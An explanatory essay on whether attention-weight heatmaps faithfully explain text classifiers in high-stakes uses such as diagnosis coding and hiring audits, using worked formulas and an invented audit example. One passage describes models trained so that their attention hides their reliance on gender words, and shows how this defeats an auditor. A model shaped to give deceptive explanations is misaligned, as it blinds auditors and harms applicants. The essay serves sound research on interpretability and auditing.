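# Attention weights, transparent reasoning and trust in high-stakes text classification

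## Text classifiers, attention weights and what counts as an explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one or more categories. For example, it might label an email as spam, a film review as positive, or a hospital record with a set of diagnoses. Many neural-network classifiers compute an attention weight for each word. These weights are never negative and add up to 1 across the text. Developers often display them to users by shading words with larger weights more darkly, and users naturally take the dark words to be the reason for the classification. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether this interpretation is justified.

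In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnoses and procedures, to hospital discharge summaries. For one summary, it predicted code 442.84, "Aneurysm of other visceral artery". The passage with the largest attention weight included "right hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm coil embolization", which describes a procedure to block off a damaged liver artery. A physician who saw the code and the passage marked the passage as informative. For another prediction, systolic heart failure, the passage with the largest attention weight was about a leaking heart valve, and the physician did not mark it as informative.

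From the aneurysm passage, a billing clerk can be certain that the summary mentions a pseudoaneurysm, which supports the code, but this is a fact about the summary that the clerk could have found by reading it. The clerk can also conclude that the passage had a large share in an average that the classifier computed. The clerk cannot yet conclude that the classifier would have withheld the code if the passage had been missing. The physician's approval can't settle this, because the physician compared the passage with the code and did not see how the classifier worked.

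In the same evaluation, the physician looked at passages from four methods for a random sample of 100 predicted codes. One method ignored the classifier and searched the summary for the phrase most similar to the code's official description. Its passages were rated informative 48 times and highly informative 20 times, compared with 46 and 22 for the attention weights. Mullenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors this method because they left out the cases where no phrase matched, about 12% of the total. The small differences mean little with only one physician, but an expert can evidently find a passage informative even when it carries no information about the model.

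### When a classification is high-stakes

A classifier typically computes a probability for each category, then picks the most probable one or, as in diagnosis coding, every category above a threshold. Mislabelling a film review does little harm. A use becomes high-stakes when the decision affects a person, errors have serious consequences and are hard to reverse, and someone must answer for the result. Diagnosis coding meets these conditions more often than its clerical appearance suggests. The codes determine how much a hospital gets paid (Beckh, Studeny et al., *The Anatomy of Evidence*, 2025), and hospitals also use them to detect adverse events and support clinical decisions.

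Other definitions are roughly similar. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations with AI assistants, grades tasks by how reversible they are, how large and important an audience they affect, and how serious a wrong outcome would be. In a 2025 memorandum, OMB, the US president's budget office, directed federal agencies to apply minimum risk-management practices to "high-impact AI". OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, applies that category to recruitment. Under this guidance, an agency should ask whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's access to employment.

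According to OPM, an output is generally not the principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the "decisional logic" and then adopts the result. An official who can see that logic only through a shaded document needs the shading to be accurate. Accountability is already fragile in these settings because, as *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) points out, so many people help design and run an AI system that the person it harms may be unable to find anyone responsible.

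### From words to a weighted average

To calculate the shading for a document of *T* words, the classifier first looks up each word in a table of vectors (lists of, say, 100 or 200 numbers), in which words with similar uses have similar vectors. An encoder then turns these into new vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$ that take context into account. The encoder can be a recurrent network, which processes the text forwards and backwards and carries information along from word to word, or a convolutional network, which combines each word with its close neighbours.

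Next comes attention. Yang, Yang and colleagues used the following form in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (2016):

$$u_t = \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(c^\top u_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(c^\top u_j)}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight at position $t$, and $h_t$ is the encoder's vector there. The matrix $W$ and vector $b$ are learned in training, and tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. The vector $c$ is also learned, is the same for all documents, and acts like a fixed query for informative words. The product $c^\top u_t$ is a single number, the score of position $t$. The index $j$ in the denominator runs over all positions. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Together, these two steps are called softmax. For a three-word text, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about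 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The classifier then forms the weighted average of the encoder's vectors and feeds it to a linear output layer:

$$v = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\beta^\top v + b_0)$$

The model also learns the vector $\beta$ and the number $b_0$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability $\hat{y}$ between 0 and 1. With several mutually exclusive categories, a second softmax replaces $\sigma$. Mullenbach and colleagues gave each of nearly 9,000 codes its own query vector, so one discharge summary has different weights, and a different heatmap, for every code.

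Because the attention weights must add up to 1, shading words by weight always makes some word at least as dark as all the others, even in a document with no evidence for the category. Each weight applies to $h_t$, which already contains information from other words, but the shading marks only the word at position $t$. Training adjusts all the learned numbers together to make the predicted categories match the correct ones, and it does not reward weights that make good explanations unless developers add a separate objective.

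Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use attention in the encoder as well. Each layer has several units called heads, which run in parallel, and each head uses its own weights to average over all the words. The layer recomputes every word's vector from these averages. A common size is twelve layers of twelve heads, which gives 144 sets of weights for every word in the document. No single set is the classifier's attention, so anyone drawing a heatmap has to pick one or combine them. Some developers avoid this choice by adding one more attention layer on top of the transformer. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, PLM-ICD, which assigns diagnosis codes. The formula above applies to its top layer, but by that point each $h_t$ has already been mixed with the vectors of other words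 many times.

### How the weights came to be read as reasons

Early papers already treated attention as explanation. Yang and colleagues' hierarchical attention network uses attention to weigh both the words within a sentence and the sentences within a document. They called $\alpha_t$ a "normalized importance weight" and wrote that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. Their heatmaps of restaurant reviews showed sentence weights in red and word weights in blue, highlighting words such as *delicious* and *terrible*. The heatmaps did not show the model's exact word weights, because Yang and colleagues multiplied each one by the square root of its sentence's weight to keep words in low-weight sentences visible.

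The weight on *good* tended to be low in one-star reviews and to rise with the rating, while the weight on *bad* tended to fall. The network was also more accurate than a version with equal weights on all six datasets, by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. These results make it likely that the weights respond sensibly to context and help a little. But neither the heatmaps nor the accuracy figures show how the prediction for a particular review would change without *delicious*, which a reader needs to know to judge whether that word decided it.

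The use of attention weights as explanations spread anyway. *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age* (2017) adapted the hierarchical network to news articles and praised its weights for giving insight into decisions, unlike "black box" methods. When Jain and Wallace (2019) questioned this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*, they listed half a dozen papers that claimed attention made models interpretable, and admitted that one of the two had written such a paper himself. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. Li and colleagues report that most studies of diagnosis coding still take their explanations from attention scores alone.

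### Importance, faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same words for different things. The importance of an input word is how much the model's output changes when someone removes or alters the word or the vector that represents it. If deleting "pseudoaneurysm" lowers the probability of the aneurysm code from 0.90 to 0.40, the word's importance is 0.50. If the threshold is 0.5, the deletion also causes a decision flip, which is a change in the predicted class.

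An erasure test makes such a removal and measures the change. What it measures depends on where it erases. Jain and Wallace delete a word from the document and run the whole classifier again. Serrano and Smith leave the encoder's vectors alone, set one attention weight to zero and rescale the others to add up to 1, which measures the importance of $h_t$ rather than of the word. Single erasures can also miss important evidence. If a summary mentions the pseudoaneurysm in four places, the classifier may still assign the code after any one deletion, and every mention will look unimportant.

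A gradient ranking orders words by how sensitive the output is to a very small change in each word's vector or weight. If a slight increase in the weight on "embolization" changes the probability ten times as much as the same increase on "history", then "embolization" ranks higher. This takes less computation than erasing words one by one, but the effect of a tiny change may differ from the effect of deleting the word.

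An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. Suppose a classifier has learned from its training data that one surgeon mostly treats aneurysms, and it assigns the corresponding code whenever the surgeon's name appears. Highlighting the name would be faithful but seem absurd to most readers, while highlighting "pseudoaneurysm" would be plausible but unfaithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. This seems right, because an implausible explanation would at least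 put the judge on guard.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They oppose using correct answers in the test as well, because wrong predictions have explanations too. Li and colleagues depart from this advice. They test highlights by removing the highlighted words, or keeping only those, and measure the change in the model's precision against the codes assigned by human coders. The change in the model's own probabilities would be a cleaner measure.

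An explanation much simpler than the model cannot be faithful for every input, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring that degree as an open problem, because the available tests make different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

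In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand how the training procedure behaves, for instance whether it will settle on a unique solution. (*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean an open path from input to output.) Lipton contrasts all three with post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a prediction without showing how the model works.

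Attention is appealing because of its decomposability. The classifier of Mullenbach and colleagues has about six million adjustable numbers, far too many for anyone to simulate, but its attention weights look like one part with a readable meaning. They are only half readable, because anyone can see what $\alpha_t$ does in the average, but the vector it multiplies has no plain-language meaning.

### Three uses of an explanation

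How much faithfulness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Often the user only has to accept or reject one output. A coder who sees code 442.84 with a shaded passage must decide whether to keep the code, and an unfaithful highlight can still help if it leads quickly to the right line of a long summary. Beckh and colleagues count near misses in their evaluation for this reason. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, even though its highlights never show how the model made its prediction. But the highlight must be faithful if the coder accepts the code because the shading seems to show that the classifier's reasoning is sound.

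In an audit, someone other than the model's builder checks whether a system relies on what it should and not on what it shouldn't. Accuracy figures are a poor guide to this. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have put them in danger. An auditor needs faithful explanations across many documents, for words with low weights as much as for those with high weights. When an auditor is checking whether a hiring classifier uses an applicant's sex, a low weight on "she" is reassuring only if low weight reliably means low importance.

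By contrast, the person affected by the decision needs reasons they can dispute. Lipton argues that such an explanation must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims and offer a way to change the decision if those claims are false. A shaded word is not such a claim by itself. A patient can show that the summary is wrong about the pseudoaneurysm, but to get the code withdrawn, they also need to know whether the classifier would have assigned it without that word.

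## Why a noisy sign of importance cannot certify a decision

A word with a large attention weight is more likely to be important than a word with a small one. Serrano and Smith accept this, yet they conclude that attention weights "should not be treated as justification for a decision". The conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because people act on imperfect signs all the time. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

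1. A highlight justifies relying on a decision only if it is true of that decision, meaning that the highlighted words really drove the output.
2. The evidence that attention weights indicate importance is a correlation, which holds across many words and documents and allows exceptions.
3. The highlight does not show which decisions are the exceptions.
4. Therefore a highlight cannot, by itself, justify relying on any one decision.

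The argument applies to a coder who keeps a code because the classifier seems to have used the right evidence, but not to one who only uses the shading to find the right line of the summary.

### Whether a justification must be true of the case

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) sets two conditions for transparency to justify a person's belief in an algorithm's output. Someone must show the person, directly or indirectly, the path that led to the output, and the person must have reasons to believe that the algorithm actually took that path. A heatmap meets the first condition by offering a candidate path. For code 442.84, the heatmap highlights "pseudoaneurysm". If the classifier in fact responded to the surgeon's name, the coder has seen a path that the classifier did not take.

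Premise 1 is too strong. A doctor who treats a patient after a positive result from a good test is justified even if the result later proves wrong. If every justification had to be true of its case, nobody could rely on a test, a witness or a classifier with 99% accuracy. A more defensible premise is that someone relying on a highlight needs good reason to think it is true of this case, and better reason when a mistake would do more harm. The critic of attention must then show more than that highlights are sometimes wrong, because the person relying on one may know how often that happens and accept the risk.

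Even an accurate highlight would not be enough to justify a decision. A highlight on the surgeon's name could perfectly reflect the classifier's behavior and still give the coder no reason to keep the code. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) discusses this gap between explaining an output and justifying its acceptance, and notes that it affects every kind of explanation. *Data over dialogue* (2025) criticizes work on explainable medical AI for neglecting justification. Users may not notice the difference. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making".

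### What a correlation of 0.40 amounts to

Researchers often use Kendall's tau to measure how well attention agrees with importance. They take every pair of words in a document and check whether both rankings put the same word of the pair first. If $C$ pairs agree, $D$ pairs disagree and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{C}{C + D} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}.$$

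A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For one group of short film-review sentences, Jain and Wallace found an average tau of 0.40 between attention weights and a gradient ranking. If the gradient ranking is right, a tau of 0.40 means that attention orders (1 + 0.40)/2 = 70% of the pairs correctly. Tossing a coin for each pair would get 50% right.

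A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, so a tau of 0.40 means that 57 pairs are in the wrong order. The heatmap's usefulness depends heavily on where those errors fall. If all 57 are among the 12 least important words, the heatmap ranks the top eight words perfectly. But with the same tau, the most important word could have the smallest weight, since that accounts for only 19 of the errors. The heatmap would then leave the decisive word unshaded.

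The average also hides differences between sentences. Jain and Wallace's figure has a standard deviation of 0.21. In a sentence one standard deviation below the average, tau is 0.19 and about 60% of pairs are in the right order. In a sentence one standard deviation above it, about 80% are. A person looking at one heatmap can't tell which kind of sentence it belongs to.

The 30% is an error rate only if the comparison ranking is reliable. Chaszczewicz cites Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of methods for scoring importance and objected that a test of agreement assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal. So attention may be better or worse than 70% suggests. This is a fair defense against the claim that attention failed a test, but it leaves anyone relying on the heatmap without a dependable error rate.

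### Whether anything marks the exceptions

Every heatmap has a darkest word, and how much that word stands out gives users only a limited clue to whether the heatmap is faithful. Serrano and Smith found that when the item with the highest weight had less effect than a randomly chosen item, the two weights tended to be close together. A heatmap with one dominant word may therefore deserve more confidence than one with several similar shades. But they also found many items with far more weight than the random item and hardly more effect.

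A more promising approach is to find out in advance where highlights work. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep producing counterexamples to show that a method is not always faithful. They suggest two ways to grade faithfulness instead. One is by model and task, so that a method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. The other is by region of the input space, meaning a set of similar inputs or even a single input. (Rudin draws a different lesson from the fact that explanations only approximate the model. As Hatherley and colleagues report, she argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model unnecessary.)

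Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal seriously challenges premise 3. A defender of the argument from noise should concede that if a hospital knew its highlights were faithful for 98% of summaries under two pages, a coder with a one-page summary could reasonably rely on the highlight for many purposes. However, Jacovi and Goldberg leave the criteria for "sufficiently faithful" to future research, and the hospital could establish the 98% figure only by testing its own classifier. The coder's justification would then rest on both the highlight and the test results.

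One can also check a single decision directly with an erasure test, by deleting "pseudoaneurysm" and seeing whether the classification changes. The test may miss repeated evidence, but it applies to the case at hand. The highlight helps by suggesting which word to delete first.

### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a hiring classifier's decisions depend on the applicant's sex, meaning that changing the words that reveal it would change the decision. The auditor has only heatmaps, and flags a decision if the shading covers a word such as "she".

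All the numbers in this example are invented. The classifier makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 turn on sex. The heatmaps flag 70% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950. (This 70% is an assumption about whole decisions and does not come from the 70% of word pairs above.)

| | Turns on sex | Does not turn on sex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 855 | 870 |
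| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flags, or 27%, are correct, so an auditor who accused the employer of discrimination in every flagged case would be wrong almost three times out of four. Of the 870 unflagged decisions, only 15, or 1.7%, depend on sex, compared with 5% of all decisions. But an auditor who cleared every unflagged decision would wrongly tell those 15 applicants, 30% of everyone with a valid complaint, that sex had played no part.

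The highlights do carry information about individual decisions, since a flag raises the probability that a decision depended on the applicant's sex from 5% to 27%. But the 27% depends on how common such decisions are, which is what the auditor set out to discover. If 500 of the 1,000 decisions depended on sex and the heatmaps were just as reliable, 350 flags would be correct and 50 false, so a flag would be right 88% of the time. The same shading on the same word in the same application can therefore imply very different probabilities, depending on how the classifier treats other applicants.

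The prospects are better if the auditor asks only about the system as a whole. Let $p$ be the true share of decisions that turn on sex, $s$ the share of those that the heatmaps flag, $r$ the share of the remaining decisions that they flag by mistake, and $f$ the total share of flagged decisions. Then

$$f = sp + r(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{f - r}{s - r}.$$

With $f = 0.13$, $s = 0.70$ and $r = 0.10$, this gives (0.13 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true share of 5%. The auditor can recover the overall share even though most of the individual flags are wrong. In practice, the estimate would also have a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points either way for 1,000 decisions (at the 95% level), falling to about 1.1 points for 10,000.

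The calculation fails if the auditor has to guess the error rates. Suppose the auditor keeps $s$ at 0.70 but guesses that the heatmaps falsely flag 5% of harmless decisions instead of 10%. The estimate rises from 5% to 12%. With a guess of 13%, it falls to zero, which clears the employer. If the auditor has the right $r$ but the true $s$ is 0.40 instead of 0.70, the same 130 flags mean that 10% of decisions depended on sex. Collecting more decisions doesn't correct these errors, because it only makes the flagged share more precise.

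The auditor could measure the rates on a sample of applications by swapping "she" for "he", along with any other words that reveal sex, and checking whether the decision changes. But an auditor who can do this for a sample can often do it for all 1,000 applications and ignore the heatmaps. The correction is most useful when the employer has kept heatmaps of all its past decisions but lets the auditor rerun only a few.

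### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same between the sample and the audit, but they may change, especially if someone has an interest in the outcome. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to put almost no attention on gender words while still relying on them.

Suppose the employer in the example does something similar after the auditor has measured the rates, so that the heatmaps now flag only 10% of the decisions that depend on sex, the same rate as for harmless decisions. They flag 5 of the 50 decisions that depend on sex and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, for a total of 100. The auditor subtracts the expected 10% of false flags and estimates that no decisions depend on sex. Fifty still do, but the heatmaps would have flagged 10% of all decisions even if 500 did. When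 $s$ equals $r$, the heatmaps contain no information about whether a decision depends on sex, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

An encoder could, without anyone intending it, consistently move information about sex from "she" into the vectors of neighboring words, which could produce low weights on "she" throughout a set of applications. These errors would all understate the word's influence, so they would not cancel out over many documents as random errors partly do. They matter most in audits, where a company would offer a low weight on a forbidden word as evidence in its defense.

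### The comparison with medical tests

Defenders of attention can reply that medicine relies on noisy tests too. Mammograms miss some cancers and raise false alarms, but doctors still use them. If a positive mammogram can justify further action, perhaps a high attention weight on a word can too.

The reply is right that noise alone doesn't disqualify a sign. But doctors know roughly how often mammograms are wrong, because researchers have compared the results with biopsies and patients' later outcomes. A positive result also normally leads to a second, more reliable test before anyone operates. The procedure stays much the same from one patient to the next, whereas each classifier learns its own attention weights. Retraining may change those weights, so an error rate measured on one version of a model may not apply to the next.

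Attention has no settled reference test equivalent to the biopsy. Chaszczewicz sees the same pattern in research on several explanation methods, including attention. Researchers introduce a method and demonstrate it in simple settings, more thorough evaluations cast doubt on it, and further evaluations disagree with one another, so practitioners can't tell when to rely on it. Chaszczewicz accepts that such methods give supplementary and potentially useful output, but finds no guarantee that attention can serve as an explanation regardless of the task. The medical comparison therefore supports using highlights as a screening test, provided someone has measured their error rates for the particular model, population and question.

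Hatherley and colleagues would give approximate explanations more credit than this. They defend post-hoc methods, which approximate a model from outside, but much of their reasoning would also apply to attention. They point out that people rely on human experts even though experts often explain their judgments in ways that don't match how they reached them. They also cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they had shaded images along with the AI system than when they had the system alone. With the images, the radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

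The comparison with experts is weaker than it looks. When a doctor says that a lump is probably harmless because it has not grown in five years, a colleague can check the old scans and dispute the inference, even if the doctor actually decided on instinct. A shaded word gives the colleague much less to check. The radiology result is good evidence for its own setting, but there the measured improvement justifies using the shading, and would do so equally well if the shading turned out to be unfaithful.

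Hatherley and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend combining explanations with other information. Following Theunissen and Browning, they include "institutional explanations", which cover why users should trust the company that built the system, what its engineers did to avoid bias and how they worked with the people who would use it. They also recommend information about the system's reliability, training data and known weak points. A clinician with this information has a much better case for relying on an output than one with only a heatmap.

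### Whether proven accuracy is enough

If a clinician has good evidence that a classifier is reliable, the heatmap may add little. Doctors were justified in prescribing aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, because it worked. Perhaps a hospital can likewise rely on a diagnosis classifier that has proved accurate on thousands of similar summaries, even if no one can explain its outputs.

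Computational reliabilism is the most developed version of this view. It derives from process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* and named four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán now applies it to algorithms in general. He defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time, and holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from such an algorithm, whether or not the person can see how the algorithm works.

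Durán does not think an accuracy figure is enough to establish reliability, though. He discusses a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from more than 1,850 identity photographs. They reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán replies that facial traits cannot justify believing that someone is a criminal, however accurate the network is. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network has no connection to either. He therefore looks for three types of reliability indicator: technical performance, a sound basis in the relevant science, and scrutiny by scientific and other communities.

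The argument from noise seems to threaten this position as well. Accuracy is a fact about many cases, and knowing that a classifier is right 95% of the time doesn't show which of its outputs are wrong. Under the strict form of premise 1, accuracy across cases can't justify relying on an output, just as a correlation across cases can't justify relying on a highlight, and almost nothing else could justify either. Under the weaker version, both could in principle provide justification. The highlight is disqualified mainly because its noise is unmeasured. A hospital can count how often the classifier's codes match those of careful human coders, but it usually has no comparable figure for how often the highlighted words drove the output.

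The reliabilist therefore has a good answer for someone who has to accept or reject an output, but even that answer has limits. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarizes a defense of computational reliabilism in medicine which holds that clinicians should not blindly follow a reliable system's recommendations, because acting on a belief may require more than being justified in holding it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the approach to teams of people and AI systems. It treats complementarity, where the team does better than either would alone, as one indicator of reliability. By that standard, a highlight could be worth including if it improved the team's results, as the shaded images did in the radiology experiment.

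Accuracy remains a poor guide for an auditor, because a hiring classifier can match past decisions very well by using the applicant's sex, if past employers did too. It is also little help to a patient who wants to dispute a code. A 5% error rate is a good reason for the hospital to use the classifier, but the patient wants to know whether this code is one of the errors. Reliabilism shows that a decision can be justified without an explanation, but that kind of justification doesn't give the auditor or the patient everything they need.

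### When trust is warranted

The account of trust in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) can explain what is wrong with trust based on a heatmap. On this account, a person trusts an AI model to keep a particular "contract", meaning a specific behavior the person expects, and accepts a risk in doing so. One contract might be that the classifier assigns correct codes, and another that it ignores the applicant's sex. A model may be able to keep the first but not the second, so evidence for one does not automatically support trust in the other.

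Trust is warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. In principle, making the model worse should then reduce the trust. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. This trust is unwarranted, because it would survive if someone damaged the model and left the interface alone. The user may still often be right, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. An attractive heatmap can create unwarranted trust in the same way.

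They distinguish two routes to warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's observed behavior, and is only as good as the evaluation, whose cases must resemble the ones the user will face. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, and requires the user to understand the true reasoning process and find that it matches their idea of good reasoning. When a coder sees "pseudoaneurysm" shaded, the heatmap matches the coder's idea of good reasoning, but it shows the true reasoning process only if it is faithful in that case.

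Jacovi and Miller also propose a way to test whether trust is warranted. Researchers measure how much people trust a model, change how trustworthy it is, and measure the trust again. For diagnosis coding, researchers could build a second classifier that relies on surgeons' names and show coders the heatmaps from both. If the coders trust the second classifier just as much, their trust in the first was unwarranted, even if the first was excellent.

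With a noisy heatmap, trust would probably fall somewhat, because the surgeon's name would appear in some heatmaps and not others. Jacovi and Miller's definition requires only that trust would change, so almost any such response might count as warranted trust. Their test is more demanding because it measures the size of the change, but it does so over a whole set of decisions. A coder whose trust responds correctly in seven cases out of ten still can't tell whether the summary on the screen is one of the other three.

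## What the mathematics says about attention and importance

The correlation of 0.40 that Jain and Wallace measured shows that attention and importance come apart, but not why. Part of the reason is visible in the classifier's formula. The output layer multiplies the weighted average $v$ by $\beta$. Both steps are linear, so the score splits into one term for each position:

$$S = \beta^\top v = \sum_i a_i s_i, \qquad s_i = \beta^\top h_i$$

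Here $a_i$ is the attention weight at position $i$, and $s_i$ is the evidence there, which is positive if the vector $h_i$ favors the category and negative if it counts against it. With $b_0$ set to zero, the classifier assigns the category when $S$ is above zero, which corresponds to a probability above 0.5. A heatmap shows $a_i$ but not the size or sign of $s_i$.

### An example with three words

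Suppose a classifier decides whether a three-word film review is favorable. The numbers are invented. The last two columns show the results of Serrano and Smith's erasure test, which removes a word's vector and rescales the other weights.

| Word | Weight | Evidence | Weight × evidence | Score after removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | +0.09 |
| delightful | 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 | −0.63 | −0.79 |
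| dull | 0.1 | −5 | −0.50 | 0.73 | +0.57 |

The contributions add up to 0.16, so the classifier classifies the review as favorable. "Film" is the darkest word in the heatmap, but removing it leaves the decision unchanged, while removing "delightful" reverses it. "Dull" has the smallest weight, but removing it changes the score about six times as much as removing "film" does.

The general formula for the change is

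$$S_{-i} - S = \frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\,(S - s_i),$$

where $S_{-i}$ is the score without position $i$. A vector's importance therefore depends on its weight and on how far its evidence lies from the weighted average. If every position carried the same evidence, removing any one of them would change nothing, whatever its weight. A favorable decision flips only when the word's contribution, $a_i s_i$, exceeds the whole score. In the example, 0.60 exceeds 0.16 and 0.06 does not.

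The missing sign matters even more than the missing size. If someone reversed the sign of every number in $\beta$, every decision would reverse, but the attention weights, and therefore the heatmap for every document, would stay the same.

The formula also partly supports defenders of attention, since a tiny weight guarantees low importance if we know how large the evidence can get. For example, if the evidence always lies between −10 and 10, removing a vector with a weight of 0.001 can't move the score by more than about 0.02. But this guarantee applies only to the vector $h_i$, not to the word at that position.

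### Vectors that contain several words

The encoder builds each vector from more than one word. In a simple encoder where a share $m_{ij}$ of the vector at position $i$ comes from word $j$, the true share of word $j$ in the final average is $\sum_i a_i m_{ij}$. If the weights from the example stay the same but half of the vector at "film" comes from "dull", the true shares are 0.3 for "film", 0.3 for "delightful" and 0.4 for "dull", so the word with the lightest shading has the largest share.

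Real encoders are not linear, so such shares can only be approximate. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated them for BERT, a widely used twelve-layer transformer, by using gradients to measure how sensitive each vector was to each input token (a word or part of a word). The median share of the token at the vector's own position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. After the last layer, some other token had a larger share at about 30% of positions.

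However, the final vectors retain information about the original words. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would have given each token less than 2%. A simple linear transformation, followed by a search for the closest match, could identify 93% of the tokens from their final vectors. Nearby words also contributed more than distant ones, so shading a whole passage should be less misleading than shading a single word.

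*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of explanation methods, describes two ways to trace information through a network's layers. Attention rollout averages each layer's matrix of attention weights with the identity matrix and multiplies the results. This accounts for some of the mixing but still omits the evidence, because it uses only the weights. Relevance propagation starts from a category's score and distributes it backward through the whole network, preserving the total at each layer. Because it covers the whole network, it includes calculations that attention weights leave out.

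### Attention as a gate

A gate in a neural network multiplies each vector by a number that controls how much of it passes through. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued that attention in single-text classification is a gate of this kind. They started from the standard formula for gating, $f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If $f$ leaves the vectors unchanged, $g$ computes the attention scores and softmax replaces $\sigma$, the result is the attention these classifiers use.

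The argument requires each score to depend only on the text being classified. It does not apply to a task such as deciding whether one sentence implies another, where the weights on the first sentence depend on the second. It also does not apply to attention inside transformers, where each token's vector helps set the weights on all the others.

Vashishth and colleagues concluded that the weights in single-text classifiers do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. The algebra alone doesn't show this, because a gate that blocks a word would reveal a good deal about that word's importance. Softmax also differs from an ordinary gate in that it divides a fixed total among the positions, so one weight can rise only if others fall. A more modest conclusion is that attention may only filter the text, while the output layer determines the prediction. This fits one of their examples, the review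 "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", in which the largest weights fell on "great", "too" and "bad". Those words suggest opposite sentiments, and the weights did not show which sentiment the model predicted.

Their experiments also suggest that these classifiers depend little on attention. On IMDb film reviews, the standard model was 90.7% accurate. Training a model with equal attention weights on all words reduced accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and shuffling the trained model's attention weights reduced it by 5.1 points. On a task with two sentences, however, equal weights reduced accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%.

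The contrast shows that the model needed its attention weights, but not that the largest weight marked the decisive word. In the two-sentence model, the second sentence could affect the output only through the attention weights, so equal weights hid it completely. The resulting accuracy of 33.9% is about what guessing among the three possible answers would achieve.

### Accurate models that look in the wrong place

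In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) tested whether users can assume that an accurate classifier's attention falls on the relevant text. They used a task they called selective dependence classification. Each input has several segments, and only one, the foreground segment, determines the correct category. The training data gives the category but does not identify the foreground segment. The model has a focus network, which assigns the attention weights, and a classification network, which receives only the weighted average.

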